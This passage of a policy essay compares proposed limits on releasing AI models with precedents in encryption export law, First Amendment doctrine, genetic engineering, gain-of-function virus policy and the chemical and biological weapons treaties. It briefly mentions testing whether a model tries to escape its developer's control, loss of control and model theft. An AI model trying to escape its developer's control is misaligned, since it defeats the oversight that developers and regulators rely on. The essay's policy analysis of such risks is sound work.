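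*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) recounts Bernstein's argument that the rules prevented him from teaching and discussing his own work. The district court agreed that the rules restricted speech before it took place. A panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court ruled for Bernstein in 1999, but the court withdrew the opinion so that more judges could rehear the case. The government relaxed its rules in early 2000, before the rehearing. The Supreme Court never considered the question, so *Bernstein* doesn't bind other courts.

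The encryption controls gave the government much more power over firms with products to sell than over code that people were willing to give away. For years, American firms sold foreign customers browsers with deliberately weakened encryption. But the controls failed to contain PGP, an email encryption program that spread abroad soon after Philip Zimmermann released it in 1991. Its supporters later printed the source code in books, which they could legally export, and volunteers overseas scanned the pages to recreate the program.

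The US government has long restricted openly published research less than other research. In 1982, pressure from the Defense Department led researchers to withdraw more than 100 unclassified papers from an optics conference in San Diego. Partly in response to such disputes, President Reagan issued directive NSDD-189 in 1985. It defined fundamental research as basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. It set a policy of leaving such results unrestricted as far as possible and classifying them if national security required control. Export rules similarly exempt research that scientists intend to publish.

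This policy gave universities a fairly clear rule and let them do most open research with foreign students and colleagues without export licences. But it works badly as a model for restricting AI release, because the legal protection depends on openness. A developer may need a licence to share secret work with a foreign partner, yet need none to publish the same work to the whole world. The Commerce Department faced this problem in January 2025, when it issued a rule that required licences to export the weights of the largest closed models but exempted open weights. In May, before most of the rule's requirements took effect, the department announced that it would rescind it.

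A dispute over bird flu research tested whether scientists could publish a finding while withholding the method. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, created viruses that carried genes from H5N1 bird flu and could spread between ferrets through the air. A US government advisory board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to publish the main results but leave out details that would let others repeat the experiments. In January 2012, flu researchers agreed to pause similar work.

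The plan required a way to give the missing details to scientists and health officials who needed them, and nobody created one in time. Export law made this harder, because the details could be subject to export controls if they were not published. In March the board reversed its position after seeing revised papers. It supported Kawaoka's unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. The Dutch government also made Fouchier obtain an export licence, which he did under protest. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

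The restrictions therefore delayed the papers by several months but didn't keep the methods secret. The dispute had a more lasting effect on funding rules for virus research. Unlike the flu researchers, AI developers can let approved scientists use a hosted model without giving them a copy. This doesn't help with a dangerous training method, though, because a scientist can't check the method without learning it.

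### What the US Constitution would allow

In the United States, a developer or researcher could challenge a restriction under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Mark and Scher analyse two policies, licensing the release of models and classifying AI research so that publishing it becomes illegal. A version listed under a newer title, Mark (2025), in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, carries a caution that it is a starting point for future work.

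Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms but not weights. Engineers write algorithms in a form that other people can read and discuss, as Bernstein did with Snuffle. Weights only instruct a machine, so Mark and Scher compare them to object code, the machine-readable form of a program. They read the Ninth Circuit as having declined to protect object code.

If courts accept this distinction, it would suit a rule that allows research and restricts release. Researchers could publish their methods, while the government would have more power over the trained model. But the distinction isn't secure, because an academic could argue that publishing weights for others to examine communicates a scientific result, which is close to the reasoning that helped Bernstein.

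Lawyers also disagree about whether the First Amendment protects the text models produce. *AI + 1A* (Barthold, 2026) argues that it does, because Americans have a right to receive information from any source and companies make expressive choices when they train models. Salib (2024) disagrees, because an AI isn't a protected speaker and its outputs don't communicate its creators' thoughts. He still thinks the First Amendment applies, less strictly, when a law burdens human speech by regulating the tools people use to speak. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect text people use AI to create. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, has warned in published comments (CDT, 2024) that the government may need to tailor its rules on open models to satisfy the First Amendment.

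#### Classifying research

Classification would be the harder policy to defend. Mark and Scher argue that using it to stop a publication would be a classic prior restraint, an order that forbids speech in advance. Courts presume that such orders are unconstitutional. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court let newspapers publish a secret history of the Vietnam War because the government hadn't justified stopping them. Mark and Scher read the case as requiring the government to show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage.

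The government obtained a court order in 1979 to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from explaining how a hydrogen bomb worked. The order achieved little, because a newspaper printed similar information and the government dropped the case. Mark and Scher wrote in 2025 that there had been no comparable demonstration of AI's destructive potential. The break-ins of summer 2026 give the government better evidence, but it would still have to connect a particular paper to a particular disaster. That would be very difficult for an ordinary paper on a topic like training models more efficiently.

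#### Licensing models

Licensing has a better chance. If the First Amendment applies at all, Mark and Scher expect courts to treat a licence requirement as an administrative prior restraint, which can be lawful if the scheme has four safeguards:

- clear standards for approving or refusing a model
- prompt decisions
- access to judicial review
- a burden on the government to justify a refusal

The outcome would also depend on what the regulator tested. A rule is content-neutral if it applies regardless of the ideas expressed, and the government then has to show that the rule is substantially related to an important interest. A test of whether a model tries to escape its developer's control might be content-neutral, since it concerns behaviour. A test of whether the model gives instructions for a biological weapon concerns the content of its answers, so a court might apply strict scrutiny,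 which requires the rule to be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest.

Mark and Scher think a licensing law could survive even strict scrutiny. They cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*, in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups in peaceful conflict resolution. The government didn't have to prove that the groups were about to attack the United States. Similarly, a court might not wait for someone to make a biological weapon before accepting a limit on models that help people make them. Mark and Scher are less confident that courts would accept loss of control as a reason, because judges may find it too abstract.

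A licensing agency would also need clear authority from Congress, which no agency has now. Mark and Scher warn that normal rulemaking might be too slow for AI, and suggest that Congress exempt the agency from parts of the process. But speed could conflict with the safeguards. If the agency rewrote its tests every few months, developers could reasonably complain that the standards weren't clear.

Due process creates a separate problem once a developer has a licence. The Constitution requires fair procedures before the government takes away property, and courts weigh the private interest, the risk of a mistake and the burden of further safeguards on the government. A developer still hoping for approval probably has no protected interest, although it could point to the money it has spent. A developer with a licence has a much stronger claim. Mark and Scher therefore recommend that the law state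 exactly when a developer gains a right, and that licences expire unless renewed.

A regulator would normally have to offer a hearing before revoking a licence. In an emergency, it could probably act before the hearing, as officials can when they seize diseased food. For a hosted model, the regulator could suspend access and restore it if the developer won the hearing. Revoking a licence for open weights would stop only new downloads from the developer, so the regulator would need to examine the model thoroughly before the first download.

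## How has the line held in genetic engineering and virus research?

For about 50 years, biologists have worked under a rule much like the one some people want for AI. They may create and study genetically modified organisms behind physical barriers, but they need permission before releasing one into the environment. Known deliberate breaches are rare, but organisms have still escaped. The rule offers little protection when a single escape could do enormous damage, as it could if an experiment made a virus more contagious.

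### From Asilomar to the European directives

In the early 1970s, scientists learned to join DNA from different organisms. Some worried that a common gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might infect people. In July 1974 a group led by the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues to hold off on the riskiest experiments. The following February about 140 people, mostly biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed that most of the work could resume if the precautions for each experiment matched its risk.

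The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, turned this idea into guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, from P1, an ordinary laboratory with good working habits, to P4, a sealed facility with airlocks and filtered air. Riskier experiments also required biological containment, which meant using a weakened strain that was unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. NIH banned the deliberate release of any organism containing the new DNA, but it also banned a few laboratory experiments, so even the original line didn't allow all research.

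NIH began to permit exceptions to the ban on release in 1978, and over the next few years it relaxed many of the laboratory rules because the early fears looked exaggerated. This probably helped compliance a great deal, because scientists had less reason to break the rules as they became lighter. A regulator of AI may have to make its rules stricter as models become more capable.

In 1990, European law put the contained use of genetically modified micro-organisms and the deliberate release of genetically modified organisms under separate directives. The current versions date from 2009 and 2001, respectively.

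| Activity | What it includes | Permission |
|---|---|---|
| Contained use | Work behind barriers that limit contact with people and the environment | Depends on four risk classes, from notifying the authorities about the premises to obtaining consent in advance |
| Release for other purposes than marketing | Mainly field trials | Consent from a national authority |
| Placing on the market | Supplying an organism to others, whether or not they pay | Consent through an EU-wide procedure, for up to ten years |

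Under the release directive, developers should reduce containment and increase the scale of release step by step, and only if the earlier steps appear safe. A laboratory can also send a modified micro-organism to another laboratory for contained use without placing it on the market. An AI rule could treat outside testers the same way, provided they had suitable security.

"Contained use" covers commercial production as well as research. For example, it includes growing modified bacteria in steel tanks to make insulin, where the insulin leaves the building and the bacteria stay inside. Internal deployment of an AI model is similar, since the model stays on the company's computers while the code it writes is used outside the company. European law requires the insulin factory to notify the authorities and take precautions that fit the risk. Anyone who cites genetic engineering as a precedent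 for restricting only release should therefore expect some duties on internal deployment too.

### Why most laboratories complied

Physical containment gave inspectors something definite to check. They could test an airlock or measure the air pressure in a room without understanding the experiment. NIH also required each institution to set up a committee to review experiments, and the members could usually tell whether a colleague's plan matched the work.

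NIH's strongest power was its control over funding. In 1980 Martin Cline, a doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, inserted modified DNA into the cells of two patients with a blood disorder, one in Israel and one in Italy, without his university's approval. NIH withdrew some of his funding, and Cline resigned as head of his division. A funder can punish a researcher this way without proving a crime, even if the experiment took place abroad.

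Companies that received no grants had much less to lose by ignoring the NIH guidelines. Most followed them voluntarily, but were not legally required to. In 1977 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, made the guidelines binding on everyone who did recombinant DNA work there, including companies.

NIH still relies on its grants for enforcement. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes replacing the guidelines with a policy on all biomedical laboratory research involving biohazards, including natural pathogens. The draft would bind any institution that receives NIH money, even for projects funded by others. According to NIH's summary of the changes (2026), a senior official at each institution would have to promise compliance in writing, and NIH would have to approve the promise every four years. One modest grant could thus give NIH influence over all of a university's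 biohazard research, but NIH would still have no influence over a company that had never applied for a grant.

### Three leaks from permitted research

#### Bacteria on a roof

The best-known deliberate breach involved "ice-minus" bacteria. Some natural bacteria help frost form on crops, and scientists had removed the gene responsible, hoping the altered bacteria would displace the natural ones and protect plants. NIH approved an outdoor test by a University of California team in 1983, but a lawsuit stopped it. In November 1985, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) gave a company called Advanced Genetic Sciences a permit for its own test.

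A few months later the public learned that the company had already injected the bacteria into trees on the roof of its Oakland headquarters in early 1985. The company argued that bacteria under the bark were contained. The EPA disagreed, suspended the permit and initially fined the company $20,000. The company carried out its first legal field test in April 1987, on strawberry plants.

The company had exploited the same sort of ambiguity that worries critics of AI rules. It had a reasonable research question, whether the bacteria harmed trees, and its own interpretation of "contained". The fine was very small compared with the value of a successful product. The delay of more than a year probably cost the company more than the fine, though lawsuits and local opposition also contributed to the delay.

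#### Rice in the food supply

LL601 was a rice variety that could survive a particular weedkiller. Aventis CropScience tested it outdoors between 1998 and 2001 and never sold it. Bayer bought the company in 2002. In 2006 traces of LL601 turned up in American long-grain rice, although no regulator had approved it as food. Japan stopped importing the rice, the European Union demanded tests, and American rice prices fell sharply.

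The US Department of Agriculture investigated for more than a year but couldn't establish how LL601 had got into the commercial supply. Pollen from a trial might have fertilised nearby rice, or someone might have mixed up seeds. The department took no enforcement action. In November 2006 it had already declared LL601 safe to grow. Farmers who lost money sued, and in 2011 Bayer agreed to pay $750 million to settle claims from about 11,000 of them.

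The payout was 37,500 times the initial ice-minus fine, and regulators imposed none of it. Private lawsuits worked because the farmers could use the rice's distinctive DNA to prove it was Bayer's, without knowing how it had escaped, and could estimate their losses from the fall in prices.

#### Wheat in Oregon

In 2013 a farmer in Oregon sprayed a field with the weedkiller glyphosate and noticed that some wheat plants survived. Tests showed they carried a gene from wheat that Monsanto had developed but never marketed. The company had tested it in 16 states between 1998 and 2005, and the Oregon trials had ended in 2001. Japan and South Korea suspended some purchases of American wheat. The Department of Agriculture couldn't determine how the plants had got there. Monsanto later settled with farmers for about $2.4 million.

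The Oregon plants appeared 12 years after the state's last trial, and officials learned of them only because a farmer happened to spray that field and report the result. A regulator that looked only at the trials might have recorded every one as a success. Any count of AI leaks can miss cases in the same way, because a stolen model can stay hidden for just as long.

None of the three organisms is known to have hurt anyone, so these cases don't show that field trials were a mistake. But the rice and wheat show that a company can follow the permitted path, decide not to sell its product and still fail to keep it out of the market. Both probably escaped during field trials, when more people handle the organism than in a sealed laboratory and the barriers are weaker. Restricted release puts an AI model at a similar stage between the laboratory and the market.

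### He Jiankui and edited embryos

Many countries let scientists edit the genes of human embryos in the laboratory but forbid anyone to use an edited embryo to start a pregnancy. British regulators, for instance, approved one such research project in 2016 on condition that the scientists destroy the embryos within 14 days. The boundary is unusually clear because transferring an embryo to a woman's uterus is a single event, and nobody can do it by gradually extending an experiment.

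He Jiankui, a biophysicist at a university in Shenzhen, crossed the line in 2018. His team recruited couples in which the man had HIV, then used the gene-editing tool CRISPR on their embryos to disable a gene that HIV needs to infect cells. One woman gave birth to twin girls that autumn, and another gave birth to a third child in 2019.

*MIT Technology Review* revealed the project on 25 November 2018, after a reporter found documents in a Chinese register of clinical trials. The Associated Press published details of the twins within hours, and He Jiankui defended the work at a conference in Hong Kong three days later. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison and a fine of 3 million yuan, about $430,000. It gave two colleagues lighter sentences and found that the group had forged ethics documents.

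China's 2003 rules prohibited this use of edited embryos but didn't make it a specific crime, so the court convicted the three under a general law against practising medicine illegally. China has since made implanting an edited embryo a crime, with a maximum sentence of seven years. The clear boundary made the breach easy to recognise, but it took a criminal court to impose a serious punishment.

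The way the project came to light is less encouraging. Several scientists outside China knew of He Jiankui's plans, and the American Nobel laureate Craig Mello learned of the pregnancy by email in April 2018. None of them alerted the public. The project became public mainly because He Jiankui wanted recognition. His team had registered the trial and prepared videos to announce it. A company using a banned AI model would instead have an incentive to keep it secret, because it would benefit most while its competitors didn't know.

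### Virus research, where the experiment is the hazard

A rule that separates research from release assumes that the research itself is fairly safe, which isn't true of some virus experiments. In gain-of-function research, scientists give an organism new or stronger properties, often to learn how it might evolve. Most of this work is harmless, but some of it could make a virus deadlier or help it spread between people. A researcher could become infected with such a virus at work and accidentally carry it out of the lab.

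#### Laboratory escapes

Pathogens have escaped from laboratories many times. In 1978 Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham in England, caught smallpox in a building where scientists were studying the virus, and became the last person known to die of it. How the virus reached her is still disputed. Researchers in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing caught SARS at work in 2003 and 2004, after the epidemic had ended. In the Beijing outbreak, nine people became ill and one died. In 2007 foot-and-mouth disease spread to English farms from a research and vaccine site at Pirbright, probably through leaking drains.

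Even the best-funded laboratories make mistakes. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) describes failures that NIH and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reported in 2014. Staff shipped live anthrax that they thought they had killed, contaminated a mild flu sample with the deadly H5N1 strain, and found smallpox vials that should have been destroyed or removed 35 years earlier.

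These incidents involved ordinary pathogens. It is much less clear whether an enhanced pathogen has ever caused an outbreak. In *High Risk Research* (2026), Congress's audit office, the GAO, found no incident, illness or outbreak in the sources it reviewed that had definitively resulted from gain-of-function research of concern. Of the eight experts it interviewed, one thought such research had caused COVID-19 "beyond a reasonable doubt", and another considered a laboratory accident possible. Epstein, a policy researcher at RAND, concludes that there is no definitive evidence for either a laboratory or a natural origin of COVID-19.

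The absence of a proven disaster is weak evidence about the size of a rare risk. Suppose each of 50 laboratories has a 0.2 per cent chance per year of letting a dangerous virus out. Over ten years the chance of at least one escape is 1 − 0.998⁵⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent, even if every laboratory obeys the rules. A regulator can reduce this risk by making each laboratory safer or allowing fewer experiments with such viruses.

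#### From the 2014 pause to the 2026 ban

The United States has relied mainly on limiting experiments, through conditions on federal funding. Officials became concerned after the dispute over publishing the H5N1 papers, and the laboratory failures of 2014 led to a pause in funding. They have rewritten the rules repeatedly since then:

| Rule | Research it covered | How it worked |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 pause | Work likely to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or transmissible in mammals | No federal funding, except for work urgently needed for public health or national security |
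| 2017 framework | Work likely to produce an enhanced pathogen that is both highly transmissible and highly virulent in people | The health department reviewed proposals before funding them |
| 2024 policy | A wider range of pathogen studies | More proposals needed special review |
| 2025 order | "Dangerous gain-of-function" research, under a broad definition | Agencies suspended funding until a new policy was ready |
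| 2026 policy | Work that seeks or risks any of seven dangerous outcomes and could seriously harm society | No federal funding, with independent review of borderline proposals |

The 2014 pause applied to particular named viruses, so it was simple to apply but would not have covered another virus that someone had made equally dangerous. The 2017 framework applied to experiments based on the pathogen they would create, whatever the starting material. This matched the danger more closely, but it required officials to predict the result of an experiment nobody had done. Some scientists objected that this was impossible. Epstein replies that a regulator has to decide whether an experiment should start before its result is known.

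Epstein counts only four proposals that reached the reviewers in seven years. The health department approved two with changes, funded only the less risky parts of another and rejected the fourth. Yet in a survey of biosafety professionals, 63 of the 361 who answered the question said their institutions did work that might create enhanced pathogens of this kind. Some respondents may have worked at the same institution or misunderstood the definition, and some of the work may not have been federally funded. But if only a quarter of those 63 answers represented separate institutions with relevant projects, that would still be about 16 institutions, four times the number of proposals reviewed.

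The wording probably explains part of the gap. Funding agencies had to refer work that they "reasonably anticipated" would create such a pathogen. A 2023 GAO audit found that this wording allowed "subjective and potentially inconsistent interpretations", according to Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS' oversight of pathogen research is lacking, report finds*. GAO recommended standard terms, but the health department hadn't adopted them by December 2025. The framework also exempted disease surveillance and vaccine production, although the government's scientific advisers had wanted any study that would create a dangerous enough pathogen to be reviewed, whatever the study's purpose.

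NIH tried a more precise test in a grant that supported work on bat coronaviruses at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. It decided that neither the 2014 pause nor the 2017 framework applied, but it made the researchers agree to stop and report back if an altered virus grew to more than ten times the concentration of the original. In 2021, NIH said that the grant holder, EcoHealth Alliance, had failed to report a relevant result promptly, which EcoHealth disputed. In January 2025, more than three years later, the health department barred EcoHealth from federal funding for five years. The numerical limit was a clearer standard than "reasonably anticipated", but NIH still depended on the researchers to report their own results.

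The 2024 policy expanded the number of studies needing special review, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). The policy also dropped a requirement that Epstein considers important. Earlier rules allowed scientists to create an enhanced pathogen only if something like it might cause a pandemic anyway. Without that condition, a scientist could create a threat that would not otherwise have existed, and then justify the work as preparation for it.

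The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an order that called for replacing it and suspending dangerous, federally funded gain-of-function research. In July, NIH suspended funding for 40 projects. Britschgi (2025) reports in *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research* that many involved bacteria and fungi that posed little danger to the public, and almost none involved viruses. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist and longtime critic of this research, accused the NIH officers who managed virology grants of not reporting dangerous projects. The officers may also have interpreted the order more narrowly than Ebright did. Either way, people responsible for funding the work made the first decision about what the rule covered.

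The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), is dated 20 July, ten months after its deadline. It bans federal funding for work that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes. These include making a pathogen more harmful or transmissible, helping it resist treatment or immunity, and recreating an extinct one. The ban applies if the result could also have serious consequences for society. A single independent body must review proposals that might meet this definition.

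Researchers must state in writing whether their proposals fall into the banned category. If a project unexpectedly enters it, they have to stop immediately and notify the funding agency within 24 hours. If the rules are broken, an institution can lose its current grants and its eligibility for new ones for up to five years. The review body may audit up to 25 per cent of the statements that a project is not covered. If it chose that many at random each year, a researcher who made one false statement a year for five years would have about a 76 per cent chance of at least one audit. To find a statement false, the auditors would still have to disagree with the researcher about a definition that depends heavily on judgement.

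Scientists disagree about whether the new policy goes too far. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who supports tighter controls, thinks agencies could implement it in ways that "range from too permissive to too restrictive" (quoted in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). The American Society for Microbiology (2026) objects that stopping research in such broad categories would weaken the country's response to outbreaks.

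The ban was also slow to take full effect. NIH announced in *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) that projects flagged under the 2025 order would remain paused until the agency had detailed rules. The projects were still on hold in early September, according to NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*. CIDRAP reported in *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that implementation was expected in mid-November.

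The policy can't ban privately funded research. Stopping all such work in the United States would require new legislation, according to a footnote. Institutions that receive federal money for life sciences must report dangerous projects funded by others, while other institutions are only "strongly encouraged" to adopt similar oversight. In general, the policy also doesn't prohibit researchers from designing a dangerous organism on a computer, but the ban becomes relevant when they propose to make it.

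### How far the comparison with AI goes

Containment is much harder to combine with useful work in AI than in biology. A scientist can learn a lot about a microbe that never leaves a sealed room, and the insulin factory makes a profit without letting its bacteria out, but an AI model can't do most of its useful work while sealed off. In 2023 Anthropic loosely modelled its AI safety levels on those for biological laboratories, though an AI developer has no single equivalent of an airlock that an inspector could test. The break-ins of summer 2026 happened during tests that were supposed to be isolated.

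Organisms and model weights also spread in different ways. Modified wheat can reproduce without human help, so an escape may continue even if everyone wants to stop it. Weights spread only when someone copies them, but a thief can hide a perfect copy on an ordinary disk. Investigators could test rice shipments for LL601 because they knew its DNA. Someone who has a suspect model can likewise compare its weights with the original, but no regulator can take samples from the world's private computers.

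The small number of organisations involved makes AI easier to regulate, at least for now. Only a handful of companies can train a frontier model, and they need large data centres that regulators can find, whereas thousands of laboratories can modify an organism. He Jiankui needed only a small team and widely available tools. An AI regulator could therefore examine every major developer more closely than NIH could examine every biology laboratory. This advantage will shrink as the cost of training a given model falls, just as gene editing became cheap enough for small teams.

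The comparison is weakest on funding. NIH could enforce its guidelines because universities depended on its grants, and the 2026 virus policy also relies on the threat of losing grants. Frontier AI companies get most of their money from investors and customers. Government contracts give officials some influence, but a company could decide that a secret model was worth more than the contracts. Controlling the supply of advanced chips would be a closer substitute for controlling grants, because a developer can't train a frontier model without those chips. It would work less well against a company that already had enough chips for its next model.

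Liability could provide some of the missing pressure, as it did with LL601. A developer that expected to pay hundreds of millions of dollars for a leak would have reason to invest in security. But the rice farmers had measurable losses and could prove where the contamination came from. People harmed by a leaked model would often lack that proof, because leaked weights are hard to trace.

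## How has the line held for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons?

Governments can't punish one another by cutting grants, as NIH could with a laboratory. When they agree to permit peaceful research and ban weapons, they have to rely mostly on definitions, declarations and inspections. The chemical and nuclear treaties provide all three. The Biological Weapons Convention has little more than a definition, and the Soviet Union ran a huge biological weapons programme while a party to it.

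### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997. It bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons, but it couldn't simply ban poisons, because industry needs many of them. Phosgene, for instance, killed tens of thousands of soldiers in the First World War and is now a raw material for plastics. Under the treaty text, OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, any toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds types and quantities that fit that purpose. (The OPCW, or Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, carries out the inspections.) The permitted purposes are:

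- industry, farming, research, medicine and other peaceful uses
- protection against toxic chemicals, such as testing gas masks
- military uses that don't depend on a chemical's toxicity
- law enforcement, including riot control

An inspector can't see an owner's intentions but can weigh what the owner has. A laboratory that tests gas masks may need a few grams of nerve agent, but it has no use for five tonnes. The negotiators put numbers on this reasoning for Schedule 1, a list of chemicals such as sarin and mustard gas that are useful as weapons and have few peaceful uses. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* gives the limits:

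| Level | Limit on Schedule 1 chemicals | Declarations and inspections |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 1 tonne at any time, and 1 tonne acquired in any year | The government answers for the total |
| Main production facility, one per country | Within the national tonne | Yes |
| One further facility for protective work | 10 kg a year | Yes |
| Other facilities for research, medicine or pharmaceuticals | 10 kg a year each | Yes |
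| Laboratories for research, medicine or pharmaceuticals | Less than 100 g a year each | No |

The treaty also limits equipment at the main facility. Each reaction vessel may hold at most 100 litres, and the production lines may not be set up to run continuously. A government that decided to cheat there would therefore need time to build up a stockpile.

A government must describe a new main facility, with an equipment list and diagrams, at least 180 days before work begins. Each year it reports how much of each chemical the facility made, received, used and stored, and forecasts production for the next year. Inspectors can compare these reports with what they find. At the 10-kilogram facilities, they also check that the amounts fit the stated purpose and that nobody has diverted any.

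This is manageable because few places need the chemicals. Only 24 countries had declared Schedule 1 facilities by October 2024 (OPCW, 2024). Britain's main facility is at Porton Down, a defence laboratory that inspectors visited in 2023, according to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2023 on the operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*. Chemicals with more commercial uses face lighter rules, and inspectors visit only a sample of the plants that make them.

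Lists go out of date, but the treaty's general definition partly makes up for this. The Novichok nerve agents were not on Schedule 1 when Russian agents used one in the English city of Salisbury in 2018. The attack still broke the treaty, because the definition covers every toxic chemical. Members then added Novichoks to Schedule 1, effective June 2020. An AI law could likewise combine a broad definition with measurable limits, so that a developer couldn't escape it by using an unlisted technique.

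#### The record

The Chemical Weapons Convention has been very successful at eliminating the weapons that governments admitted having. By July 2023, inspectors had verified the destruction of every declared stockpile, a total of 72,304 tonnes (OPCW, 2023). All but four countries have joined the treaty.

It has been less successful at stopping use. OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session of the Conference* (2025) lists documented chemical attacks in Iraq, Malaysia, Syria and the United Kingdom. Some of these needed so little poison that no quantity limit that allows research could rule them out. In 2017, two women killed the half-brother of North Korea's leader at a Malaysian airport by smearing a nerve agent on his face.

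The treaty is weaker on riot control. Police may use tear gas, but armies may not use it as a method of warfare. Members must declare which riot-control chemicals they hold but don't have to accept regular inspections of them. Between November 2024 and June 2025, three OPCW reports confirmed the tear gas CS in samples that Ukraine had collected along the front line. The OPCW didn't try to establish in these reports who had used it. The organisation's head concedes that inspectors can't verify that members use these chemicals only for riot control. The treaty permits the chemicals for a particular purpose without measuring anything, much as a bare research exemption would for AI.

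#### Syria

Syria joined the treaty in September 2013, a few weeks after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. It joined under pressure from Russia and the United States, to avoid air strikes, according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026). It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped remove and destroy.

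From 2014 on, the inspectors reported that they couldn't confirm that Syria's declaration was complete. They also found the Syrian armed forces responsible for several later attacks. The other members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, but this didn't reveal the missing weapons.

The inspectors got much better access only after President Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024. The United Nations' *Syria Chemical Weapons Concerns Widen with New Evidence* reports that more than 100 further locations may have been involved. The United Nations' *‘Momentous Discovery’ Marks ‘Major Leap Forward’ in Accountability for Syria’s Chemical Weapons* reports that in May 2026 a team found a "significant amount" of undeclared weapons, materials and documents, including rockets of the type that hit Ghouta. The new government then declared another production facility and a chemical used to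 make nerve agents. A UN official told the Security Council that inspectors had verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs by early September (United Nations, *The situation in the Middle East*, 2026).

For more than a decade, the inspectors were right to doubt Syria's declaration, but they couldn't prove the full extent of the deception. The treaty has a stronger tool, the "challenge inspection", which any member can demand at short notice for any site in another member country, but none did in the treaty's first 25 years. A government that demands one risks embarrassment if the inspectors find nothing, and probably a demand in return. Still, even Syria's dishonest declaration was worth having, because Syria gave up 1,300 tonnes of chemicals that its army could otherwise have used.

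### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It bans biological agents and toxins of types and in quantities that have no justification for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". This test is nearly the same as the chemical treaty's, but the convention has no numerical limits, no declarations that the treaty itself requires and no inspectorate. A member that suspects another of a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block action.

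The Soviet Union was one of those five, and one of the three governments that kept the treaty's official documents. At about the time it signed, it began a major expansion of its biological weapons programme. From the mid-1970s, much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that posed as a civilian pharmaceutical organisation. Biopreparat also made real medical products, which gave its laboratories and fermenters a plausible purpose.

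In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth, but the treaty gave them no right to visit. The best evidence came only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. Matthew Meselson, an American biologist, and his colleagues were then able to work in Sverdlovsk and showed that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

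The long silence is a reason to be cautious about relying on whistleblowers. The programme employed tens of thousands of people at its height. If 30,000 people each had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of exposing it, there would be a 95 per cent chance that at least one did. But the employees lived in a police state, and many knew only about their own part of the work. An AI company can't imprison its staff, but it can divide up a secret project in a similar way.

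#### The protocol that failed

From 1995, governments negotiated a protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention that would have added declarations, facility visits and investigations. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. American officials argued that it wouldn't detect cheating and would expose secrets about biodefence and commercial products. The talks collapsed, and the treaty still has no inspectorate.

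The American objection had some merit. A country can keep a tiny sample of bacteria and grow a stockpile when it wants one, so a limit like the chemical treaty's 100 grams would achieve little. The same fermenter can make a vaccine or a weapon, and staff can sterilise it before inspectors arrive.

But Iraq's experience suggests that inspectors can find a large programme by tracking its supplies. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors learned that in 1988 Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, the nutrients used to grow bacteria. Its hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year. Faced with this sort of evidence, Iraq admitted in July 1995 that it had produced biological agents in bulk. It didn't admit filling bombs and missile warheads with them until August, after Hussein Kamel, who had overseen its weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. The inspectors had exceptional powers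 because Iraq had lost a war. By tracking supplies, they might well have found a programme as large as Biopreparat, but they wouldn't have found a small laboratory.

Computation is a similar input for AI, and industry has similar objections. Large pharmaceutical companies disliked the idea of inspections at their plants, whereas chemical companies had helped negotiate the chemical weapons treaty. A frontier AI developer has at least as much reason to worry about inspections as the pharmaceutical companies did, because a visitor who learned one good training method could save a competitor months of work.

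### Nuclear weapons

In 1946, when the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, its government asked a committee how the world might control them. The result was *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, named after Dean Acheson of the State Department and David Lilienthal, who chaired its board of consultants. The committee unanimously rejected the obvious plan, in which countries would promise not to build bombs and international inspectors would check.

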